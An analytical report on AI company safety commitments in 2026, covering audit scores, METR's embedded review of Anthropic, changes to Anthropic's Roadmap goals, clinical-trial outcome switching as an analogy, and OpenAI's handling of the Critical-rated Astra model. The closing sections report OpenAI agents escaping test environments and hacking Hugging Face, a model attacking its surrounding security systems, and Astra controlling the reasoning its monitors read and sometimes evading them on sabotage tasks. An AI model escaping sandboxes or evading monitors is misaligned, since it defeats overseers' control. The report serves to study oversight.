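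The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on securing their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, averaging 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on this, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

Those eleven companies may still have protected their models, since a zero meant only that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence. Just one of the eight commitments required companies to report anything publicly, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft.

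A zero can be weak evidence that a company lacks a programme. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 80% of companies have a programme to detect employees who might steal a model, but only a quarter of those disclose it. Then 20% of all companies get the point and 80% get a zero. Three-quarters of the companies with a zero do have a programme, so an outsider who sees a zero should lower the probability that a company has a programme only from 80% to 75%.

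For practices that companies like to advertise, a zero is much stronger evidence that the work isn't being done. If 80% of companies attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) and 90% of those publicise it, only about 29% of the companies with a zero are doing the work. The same score can therefore mean different things for red-teaming and for security.

Some companies may also have had little to disclose. The July 2023 commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available, and the September version only to models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues thought the security commitment was inappropriate for companies that largely don't build models. Meta was among the companies that scored zero. It was giving away the weights of its main models at the time, although the commitment still covered any weights it had not released.

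High scores are also uncertain, because companies influence them by choosing what to publish. The six best performers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. They may be more careful than the others, or they may have more staff to write about what they do. The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything, since a company that had tested its models the same way for years would get the same credit as one that started because of its promise to the White House.

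The researchers recommended that companies also promise to report what they have done, for example six months after making a commitment. Silence would then be more informative, because a company that published nothing would have broken its promise. A promise to report would also make the 2026 White House accord easier to check.

### What auditors can find inside a company

An auditor with inside access doesn't have to guess what a company's silence means. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's own risk assessments. In 2025 Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotaging people's work. It gave METR unredacted drafts of that argument for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR thought the process was a real improvement in outside scrutiny, but warned that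 its methods would not hold up if a company tried to game them.

METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In May 2026, it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI automating AI research, and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey was weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and question framing. Some of Anthropic's other evidence was not public, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

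Anthropic's threshold for automated research was a doubling of the 2018–2024 pace. In the public version of its next risk report, in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that a factor above two "seems plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

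In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought that they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A small difference in wording between the public and private versions of Anthropic's report made Anthropic seem more certain in public than it was. Only someone with the private version could have noticed this, and such a difference can matter a great deal when a company is judging whether it has reached its own threshold.

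METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

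Even with this access, METR was far from certain. Its main estimate from test scores was that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress might have looked slower than it was, or its models might be less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but it could not run an experiment in which Anthropic did the same work without AI.

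The public saw still less, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Its reason was that some details could help other AI developers move faster. This is a reasonable concern about research on speeding up AI development, but it could also be used to justify redacting evidence that embarrasses the company.

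METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about the evidence it saw, and METR had to trust Anthropic to some extent about the rest.

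### When Anthropic has to let outsiders in

Anthropic's written rules guarantee much less access than METR received. Version 3.0 of the RSP calls for an independent review of a risk report only if Anthropic judges that the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". The reviewer must assess, among other things, whether the redactions materially change the report's conclusions.

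The rule could fail when people most need it, because mistakenly deciding that a model isn't "highly capable" also removes the outside review. METR's disagreement over the early warning threshold shows that two careful groups can read the same evidence differently.

Anthropic also has a third party check every year whether it has followed its main procedural commitments. The auditor could notice that a risk report was late or that a decision lacked the board approval it needed, but would not necessarily notice that the report's argument was wrong. Such a review could have caught the late round of testing that Anthropic disclosed in 2024, but it would not have resolved METR's objections to the staff survey.

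Williams and Freund concluded that Anthropic would still be "grading its own homework". Anthropic replies that no well-established organisations yet exist to carry out broader reviews. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them, because new auditors would then know they had a customer.

Embedded evaluators could close some of the gap. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic came close to this, but ended in October. An evaluator who stayed all year could watch the company make a decision instead of reconstructing it from documents and interviews. But evaluators who stay that long may become friendly with the people they judge, or hope to work for the company later.

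### Who pays the auditor, and who chooses

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, though Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. METR still needs Anthropic's permission to do another assessment, so it may hesitate to offend the company. METR's published criticisms suggest that it has not hesitated much so far.

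A company that hires its own auditor has more influence over the verdict. Suppose each auditor has a 20% chance of approving the company's doubtful safety case. If the company can quietly approach five auditors who decide independently, the chance that at least one approves is 67%. Requiring companies to disclose every auditor they approach, and every result, would make this harder.

The best evidence on the problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to choose and pay private auditors to check their pollution every year. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Under the existing system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it.

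The researchers randomly chose a group of plants, assigned auditors to them at random, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants also polluted less, presumably because their operators expected honest reports.

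The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plants. AI safety is also harder to audit than a chimney's emissions, which a second inspector can measure again. Two honest experts may disagree about whether a safety argument is strong, so the choice of auditor matters more, because a company could pick a sincere expert who already shares its views.

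The White House accord lets each company hire its own auditors. An industry standards body, an idea under discussion in September 2026, could instead collect fees from all the companies, assign auditors and have a second team repeat part of each audit. It would need some independence from its members, because a few large companies would provide most of its money and could otherwise choose lenient auditors together. Anthropic's proposal on embedded evaluators, due on 15 December, will be most useful if it specifies who may appoint evaluators, who may dismiss them, and what they may publish over the company's objection.

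## Changing a goal before it is due

An evaluator inside a company can judge it only against its current goals. If the company drops or softens a goal before it is due, nobody can show that the company failed to meet it.

Companies need some freedom to change goals before they are due. If goals could never change, Anthropic would have had to keep running its fruitless checks of training data. But a company that can change any goal at any time never has to miss one. Suppose a company sets 20 goals and is going to meet only 12. If it expects six of the eight failures and quietly removes those goals, its record will show that it met 12 of 14, or 86%, although it met only 60% of its original goals.

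A long list of changes can also be a sign that the goals were precise. OpenAI's research intern goal, by contrast, was too vague to need revising.

### Anthropic's rule on revisions

Anthropic says it may change its Roadmap but will "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". It can still weaken a goal for other reasons, such as learning that the goal was a mistake or finding something more useful to do.

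The distinction between being unable to meet a goal and choosing to delay it makes sense, but outsiders will find it hard to apply. Suppose a security team is behind on two projects and moves everyone to the more important one. The team couldn't finish both, but it chose which to delay, so the company can truthfully call this a change of priorities. Almost any company short of staff could say the same about almost any delay.

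Two duties in the RSP support the rule. Anthropic promises to keep past Roadmaps online, and it must discuss changes to the Roadmap and any missed goals in its risk reports.

### The Roadmap's record

Anthropic set the Roadmap's first eight goals on 19 February 2026. One was to launch "moonshot" security projects, ambitious attempts to protect its models from the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic later added deadlines for two such projects and then two policy goals, bringing the total to twelve pieces of work, each with its own date. The archive page *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the earlier wording of goals that Anthropic has completed or retired.

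| Goal as first published | First deadline | Changes, with Anthropic's reason | Result by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select and begin one to three moonshot projects | 1 April 2026 | None | Met, with two projects |
| Write an internal report on data retention and set new goals based on it | 1 April 2026 | None before the deadline | Report finished on 29 March, no new goal set |
| Secure research environment, Phase 1: list the components needed and make a first analysis of costs and timelines | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, to put resources into broader security work | "Broadly achieved", without matching physical controls |
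| Publish ambitious proposals for managing AI risks worldwide | 1 July 2026 | None | Declared fulfilled on 8 July |
| Build a prototype of "provable inference", which ties an output to a particular model | 30 September 2026 | Renamed "inference verification" at completion, because the old name was too narrow | "Broadly achieved" and "in full" |
| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its constitution more systematically | 1 October 2026 | Deadline for publishing new versions reworded in July, to clarify it | Partly met, retired on 19 October |
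| Find more ways past its safeguards than its bug bounty participants do | 1 January 2027 | None | Met on 6 October |
| Automate investigations of attacks that misuse its models | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI analyse them ("eyes on everything") | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| Complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Two areas added in October, because Anthropic is expanding its own data centres | Open |
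| Publish a policy proposal on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | None | Open |
| Publish a proposal on the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 | None | Open |

The secure research environment is the only goal whose deadline Anthropic postponed. It was meant to show, on a very small scale, what Anthropic's work would look like under extreme security, including isolated networks and matching physical controls. On 5 May, ten days before Phase 1 was due, Anthropic moved the deadline back by four and a half months. It said the resources would do more for safety if spent on the broader security goal due in July 2027. It also admitted that, after early discussions, it doubted isolated networks were feasible within a year or two.

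That may well have been the right decision. Outsiders can't tell whether it also hid problems with the project, because Anthropic didn't say how far along Phase 1 was. Anthropic also didn't say in its October update how much the extra resources had helped the broader goal, which would have been the best evidence for the reason it gave.

In October Anthropic reported that it had built prototype environments and listed the security controls it needed, but had not focused on physical controls "in favor of other work". In the archive, it marks the moonshot projects only as "Completed". The October report is the better account, although it may be too hard on Anthropic in one respect. Phase 1 required only a list and a first analysis of costs and timelines. Anthropic went beyond a list by building prototypes, and the physical controls were part of the overall project but not clearly due in Phase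 1.

The prototype for provable inference is easier to judge. Anthropic promised one and built it to run on the systems that serve its users. Outsiders can also examine a post about its progress on the technique, listed on Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page.

### Goals with two readings

A company can commit to different things in a goal's summary and in its details, as Anthropic did with its data retention goal. In the summary, Anthropic said it would finish the analysis and "set new Frontier Safety Roadmap goals based on it". In the details, it said that within six weeks of finishing the report it would either publish a new goal or announce that it wasn't doing so. It finished the report three days early and announced on time that it would not publish a new goal. This met the goal as written in the details, but Anthropic had not set the new goals described in the summary.

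The policy goal left even more room for interpretation. On 10 June, three weeks before the deadline, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* that Anthropic had published two policy frameworks. Anthropic (2026) describes one of them, the Advanced AI Framework, as what governments should do "in the near term" about the most serious risks. Its proposals include testing the most capable models, using external evaluators and disclosing incidents.

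In February Anthropic imagined a "regulatory ladder", with rules that would become stricter as the risk grew and might eventually resemble those for nuclear energy. In October it wrote that its framework focused on dangerous deployments and that governments might also need to target the pace of development. The framework therefore left open some issues that the goal had raised. But Anthropic had promised only to develop and share "ambitious" proposals, and it would be hard to argue that it hadn't done so.

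### The retired alignment goal

Anthropic changed the wording of its constitution goal in July. The original text gave the company 90 days from "relevant internal updates" to publish a new version of the constitution. Under the new text, the 90 days start when Anthropic deploys a model trained on the new version.

Anthropic called this change a clarification, but it can delay the deadline by months. Suppose Anthropic rewrites the constitution on 1 March and deploys a model trained on it on 1 June. If the rewrite counts as a relevant update, the old deadline would be 30 May and the new one 30 August. There is a good argument for the change, since a draft that never shapes a deployed model may not be worth publishing. But a reader who saw only the word "clarified" might not realise that the deadline had been loosened.

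When Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October, 18 days after it was due, it reported some progress. The public constitution was up to date, and methods for studying what happens inside a model had become an important part of its alignment assessments, which test whether the model behaves as intended. But Anthropic had also promised to "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that its models are safe, and it admitted doing this less extensively than it had intended, without giving a reason. Its rule on revisions was written for exactly this situation, but nobody can apply it without knowing the reason.

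Anthropic said it was retiring the goal while it considered which goals are most effective for alignment. The October Roadmap therefore has no dated goal for alignment, one of its four main areas. Anthropic may have good reasons to think before setting another goal, but a deadline for deciding would have helped.

The archive contains no statement on whether Anthropic considers the goal missed. Anthropic's first risk report after August's is due by the end of February 2027 and must discuss the change and any failure to meet a goal. Readers can check that report for a clear answer.

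### Counting the results

Seven of the twelve pieces of work have closed. Each row of the table applies a stricter rule to those seven by adding to the rule in the row above.

| Rule for counting | Met | Missed or partly met |
|---|---|---|
| Accept Anthropic's own verdicts, and count the retired goal as partly met | 6 | 1 |
| Use the first published deadline | 5 | 2 |
| Don't count "broadly achieved" as met | 4 | 3 |
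| Require the new data retention goals promised in the summary | 3 | 4 |

A strict reading of "broadly achieved" that still accepts the revised deadline lowers the count from six to four, because Anthropic used the phrase for both moonshot projects. The fairest total is probably five. The provable inference prototype seems to match what Anthropic promised, and the details of the data retention goal allowed Anthropic not to set a successor. But Phase 1 missed its original deadline, and Anthropic fell short of its own standard on the constitution goal.

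Meeting five of seven goals is a decent record for research and security work, but it is less impressive because three of the five were easier to meet. Anthropic met those three by starting projects, writing a report and publishing proposals, and it set no standard of quality for any of them. The other two, the prototype and the red-teaming contest, required something to work.

Anthropic also stated how confident it was in some goals, which is unusual and lets outsiders judge its forecasts. It was "highly confident" that it would begin the moonshot projects and finish the data retention report, and it did both. It had only moderate confidence in the red-teaming goal, which it met almost three months early. It had high confidence in the parts of the constitution goal that didn't depend on studying models' inner workings. Those parts seem to include at least some of the red-teaming that fell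 short. Four cases are far too few to show whether Anthropic is overconfident, but 40 could be informative.

### When events overtake a deadline

A company can also weaken a goal by keeping its date the same. In its RSP, Anthropic ties several Roadmap goals, including "eyes on everything", to the point when AI dramatically speeds up AI research.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that on 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors it had met this threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The deadline for "eyes on everything" was still seven weeks away. The records would help Anthropic notice an employee or an AI model tampering with its research. Detecting such tampering matters more as AI does more of the research.

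Anthropic had not broken its rule, which concerns making goals less ambitious. But if a danger arrives early, keeping the old deadline has much the same effect as postponing it. A better rule would also require the company to review its remaining deadlines whenever it reaches a threshold and say whether it can bring any forward.

### The proposal due on 15 December

The policy proposal on embedded evaluators was still open on 5 December 2026, ten days before its deadline. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) came out on 15 October, four days before Anthropic added the goal. It announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access", and that Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. But the update explains what Anthropic does, while the goal is to propose how governments can support such work.

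Anthropic's chief executive has come closer in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation on advanced AI. Two of the other principles, speed limits on AI that improves itself and pacing the frontier of AI, bear on the goal due in January. Amodei called the essay an "early outline", so it would be odd for Anthropic to count it as the finished proposal. If Anthropic points to an existing document, as it did for the policy goal in July, readers can check whether it covers funding, access and independence, as the goal requires.

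### Rewriting a rule after breaking it

Anthropic has revised its RSP more often than its Roadmap, and some of those revisions followed its own failures. The three-day delay it disclosed in October 2024 was one of four cases in which it had fallen short of the policy's exact wording. In the other three, it had replaced some placeholder tests of its models' autonomy without updating the policy, run tests without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and failed to design one set of tests around the safety margin the policy described.

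Anthropic responded to the missing techniques by tracking such omissions more carefully. In the other three cases it changed the policy's text, lengthening the interval between tests, removing an ambiguity about the placeholder tests and noting that it couldn't yet predict the safety margin with confidence. These were reasonable lessons from the first year of a new kind of policy, and Anthropic judged that none of the failures had created more than minimal risk. Still, in three of the four cases, the company's conduct came to match the policy at least partly because the company changed the policy.

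A change in May 2025 is harder to assess. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard had excluded attacks by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic revised a footnote to widen the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a government was behind them. Eight days later, it announced that it had put ASL-3 protections into effect. The revision may have settled the disagreement among staff that Karnofsky described, but it also made the standard easier to meet shortly before it applied.

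### Outcome switching in clinical trials

Medical researchers have much more experience with goals that change. A trial may measure dozens of things, such as deaths, heart attacks, pain and days in hospital. If researchers can choose the main result after seeing the data, they can usually find one that makes the treatment look good. Replacing the planned measure this way is called outcome switching.

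A well-known example is Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in teenagers. Jon Jureidini, Leemon McHenry and Peter Mansfield reconstructed its history from company documents in *Clinical trials and drug promotion* (2008). The original plan had two primary outcomes and six secondary ones, and the drug did not significantly beat a placebo on any of them. The investigators tested at least 19 more. Four of the 27 favoured the drug, and the published article presented it as effective. If a useless drug had an independent 5% chance of appearing to work on each of 27 measures, it would appear to work on at least one 75% of the time.

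Researchers now normally register a trial before it begins by entering its plan in a public database, such as the US government's ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. The plan includes the primary outcome, the main measure they will use to judge the treatment. They can edit the entry later, but the database keeps the old versions and their dates. In 2005, leading medical journals began refusing to publish new trials that researchers had not registered in advance.

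*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), by Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, reviews 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance, but none of the earlier ones.

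Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. If researchers had been free to report that benefit as the main result, about half of the later trials would have looked successful, close to the rate before 2000.

The main objection is that other things changed along with registration. Doctors had better treatments for heart disease by the 2000s, so a new drug had less room to improve on ordinary care, and researchers may already have found the easiest improvements. Kaplan and Irvin showed that the share of trials using a placebo had not changed, so a change in placebo use can't explain the results. But patients in a placebo group could still receive better ordinary care than they would have in 1980. Because every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, the study can't separate the effect of registration from the effects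 of anything else that changed around the same time. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a small number of trials in one field.

### Registration without enforcement

A public plan has little effect if nobody compares it with the results. In *COMPare* (2019), Ben Goldacre and colleagues examined all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each article with the trial's protocol if one had been public before the trial started, and otherwise with its registry entry. They accepted a changed outcome if the article disclosed the change.

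On average, the articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without disclosing that these were new. The team found problems that needed correcting in 58 of the trials and sent the journals a letter about each trial. The journals published 23 of the letters.

Editors at one of the journals, the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, objected that early registry entries are often vague or out of date, and that a trial's unpublished protocol might contain a legitimate change that COMPare had missed. That is a fair criticism of COMPare's exact numbers, but readers can't check an unpublished protocol. An undisclosed change may also be harmless, and COMPare did not measure how often the changes made the treatment look better.

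*Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2009), by Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues, found a discrepancy between the registered and published primary outcomes in 46 of 147 adequately registered trials. The researchers could tell whether the discrepancy favoured a statistically significant result in only 23 of these, and in 19 of the 23 it did. Random mistakes would be unlikely to favour significant results so often, although the other 23 trials might have shown a different pattern.

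An AI company sees its own progress every week, so it nearly always knows something about the likely result when it changes a goal. Medical researchers can often avoid this problem. In many trials, nobody treating or assessing the patients knows who received the drug until the end, so researchers can change the main outcome before then without knowing which choice would help them.

### What a change log needs

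The trial evidence suggests that a company should record four things whenever it changes a goal. It should keep the old text so that readers can compare the versions. It should give the date, because a change made a week before the deadline deserves more suspicion than one made a year before. It should give a reason specific enough to check later. It should also disclose what it knew about the result when it made the change, including whether it expected to miss the original goal.

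Two of Anthropic's changes show how far its log meets these requirements.

| Record | Secure environment delay | Constitution deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Old text | Kept in the archive | Kept in the archive |
| Date | 5 May, ten days before the deadline | 10 July, twelve weeks before the goal was due |
| Reason | Broader security work would do more for safety | The old wording was unclear |
| What Anthropic knew | It doubted that isolated networks were feasible soon, but did not say whether Phase 1 was on schedule | It did not say whether it was about to exceed the old 90-day limit |

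Anthropic does well on the first three, and its log is thorough enough to include a correction to a mistyped date. The fourth is the most important for telling whether a company changed its mind or was avoiding a missed goal. Anthropic could have met it in May by adding one sentence saying whether it expected to finish Phase 1 on time if it kept the resources there.

The log should also distinguish the date something happened from the date the company announced it. Anthropic finished the policy framework in June but declared the goal fulfilled on 8 July, a week after the deadline. Anyone who checked the Roadmap on 2 July would have seen that the deadline had passed, but not whether Anthropic had met the goal.

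When a document is long, publishing its old versions isn't enough to show readers what changed. Anthropic publishes "redlines" that mark every insertion and deletion in its recent RSP updates, but it has none for version 3.0, the rewrite that removed the promise to pause. A redline of a complete rewrite would be almost unreadable, but a table listing each old commitment and what became of it would be easier to follow. Readers most need such a guide for the biggest changes, where they have the most trouble finding what is missing.

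### Changes hidden by redactions

The public log can't show changes to unpublished text. If Anthropic dropped items from its unpublished list of security improvements, for example, the wording of the public goal could stay the same. In October, Anthropic announced that it had added physical security at its data centres and "platform security" to that goal, but outsiders can't know whether it would announce a removal as readily.

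Anthropic has a stricter rule for redactions in its risk reports than in the Roadmap. In risk reports, it must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly. For the Roadmap, it gives only general reasons and doesn't mark where text is missing.

Anthropic couldn't easily hide a weaker goal from everyone, because staff and the board see the unredacted version, but outsiders might never hear about any objections staff or the board raised. Anthropic could publish how many redacted items it has added, removed and completed since the previous version, and its outside auditor could check those numbers against the unredacted version in the yearly audit.

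## What happens when a threshold is reached

An auditor can check whether a company has quietly weakened an if-then commitment, but nobody can find out whether the company will keep it until its condition is met. Such conditions were met at both OpenAI and Anthropic in the second half of 2026. OpenAI slowed work on a model called Astra because the model might be able to hack well-defended systems by itself. Anthropic announced that it had reached its threshold for AI speeding up AI research, but its policy did not clearly require it to stop anything.

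### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out the two ways a model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. One is to produce working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against many well-defended critical systems, without human help. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. The other is to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. Neither condition includes a number, so people could disagree about whether five systems count as "many".

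If a model reaches that level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development", but only until it has specified suitable controls. The halt could last just an afternoon if the company had prepared its list of controls in advance. The controls then have to be in place while work continues. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, confirms that the framework requires safeguards "even for internal deployment".

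### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had already slowed down for a different reason. In July, agents running one of its hacking tests broke into Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks, while their safeguards were deliberately lowered. Astra was not involved. OpenAI later concluded from its own tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack.

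On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how staff reviewed the affected jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

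OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. Under the new rules, if monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This if-then rule is more precise than anything in the Critical definition because it sets a time limit and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

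OpenAI took these July measures in response to something its agents had done. The capability thresholds, which concern what a model is able to do, did not prompt them. In August the company acknowledged that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

### Acting on a doubt

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from new tests that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. The next day it announced this and stricter controls, including isolated test environments, encryption of the model's weights and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026)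 quoted Altman as writing, "Given its cyber capabilities, we need a little longer to do this safely."

OpenAI acted more than three weeks before it formally announced, on 1 September, that Astra had crossed the threshold. It deserves credit for not waiting for proof. But it never announced that it had stopped all development of Astra, and work that met the new controls continued.

This kept the promise to halt only if the controls OpenAI specified on 7 August were good enough for a Critical model. If they were, the halt could have ended within a day of the finding. OpenAI itself judged whether they were good enough, and outsiders have little to check that judgement against.

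The slowdown was still substantial. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold and many Astra workloads remained paused. Forkast quoted Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's alignment work, as saying, "We are very far from everything running back to normal." OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements.

The table separates the restrictions by cause.

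| Restriction | What prompted it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown of a service used for training | The Hugging Face incident and related discoveries | Temporary, with tighter rules afterwards |
| Pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | The incident | Two weeks |
| Pause in Astra work that fell short of the new security standard | The finding of 6 August | Until each piece of work complied |
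| Monitoring whenever Astra used tools, beyond training and tests | The finding of 6 August | Still in place at release, when OpenAI extended it to customers |
| Hold on the largest reinforcement learning run | Apparently both | Until 28 August |

The two-week pause most resembles the pauses people imagined when companies first published these policies, but it came from the incident. The framework's clearest effect was on Astra after 6 August. Even there, its influence is uncertain, because the company's agents had just hacked another company, which gave it many other reasons to restrict a model that was better at hacking.

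### What the restrictions cost

OpenAI published unusually good evidence on what happens when a threshold is reached. In the reinforcement learning workloads it analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell a further 59.2% in the week after 7 August. The allocation to other models rose 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

The percentages are enough to work out roughly how the total changed. If OpenAI was using 100 units of computing power on these workloads beforehand, Astra-class models must have accounted for about 25 of those units for the percentages to be consistent.

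| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 | −15.1 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 | +12.8 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 | −2.3 |

OpenAI therefore cut its use of the restricted models by more than half, but only about 2% of the computing power went unused because researchers used the chips for other work.

The real loss was higher than 2%, because researchers presumably preferred their original plans. If each unit they moved was half as valuable in its new use, the loss would equal about 8.7 units. OpenAI also had to delay parts of Astra's development, and it wrote that the tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring also takes ongoing computing power, which OpenAI put at roughly 20% of what it takes to run the monitored models.

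Reinforcement learning had already declined sharply after 20 July, and most of the Astra computing between then and 6 August went to testing the safety improvements. The 59.2% fall came on top of that earlier cut, for which OpenAI gave no percentage, so a comparison that began before the incident might show a much larger loss.

The August restriction seems to have kept one dangerous model out of insecure environments, but it did much less to slow OpenAI's research as a whole. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* pointed out that these figures come from a company that wanted its restriction to succeed. A company that resented a regulator's restriction might look harder for ways around it.

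The figures are also relevant to the fear that a company that pauses will be left behind. If a pause covers only one model, the company can keep most of its chips and researchers busy, so it has less to gain by breaking its promise. This makes narrow promises more believable. The same may not hold for a pause on all advanced training, because the company would have far fewer useful places to move its computing power.

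### The terms of Astra's release

On 1 September, OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical. In tests led by experts, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. In one attack, opening a file in the browser was enough to let the attack run commands on the computer.

The same announcement said that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model two days later, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. It had never publicly described Astra as both Critical and inadequately protected. This may simply reflect its decision to treat the model as Critical from early August. But a company that controls both judgements can also delay judging a model Critical until it is ready to announce that the safeguards are sufficient.

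OpenAI first gave Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. It planned to expand access for defenders later through its Daybreak Blue programme. Accounts it considered higher risk would get more refusals, and a monitoring system could stop an agent that seemed to be acting without authorisation. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI accepted these limits would also block some legitimate work to fix security flaws.

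The evidence for the safeguards was encouraging. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only the models' own refusals, not OpenAI's separate filters. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of cases, while Astra never did.

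According to the system card, Astra is better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded at sabotage tasks. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and it regards monitoring as a backup to good behaviour. Still, OpenAI released its first Critical model while monitoring, one of the main safeguards, was becoming less reliable.

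That did not clearly break the framework, which requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but sets no fixed bar for what is sufficient. If OpenAI had promised in advance that its monitors would catch, say, 95% of deliberate sabotage attempts, outsiders could have compared Astra's results with that figure.

### How Anthropic redefined its AI research threshold

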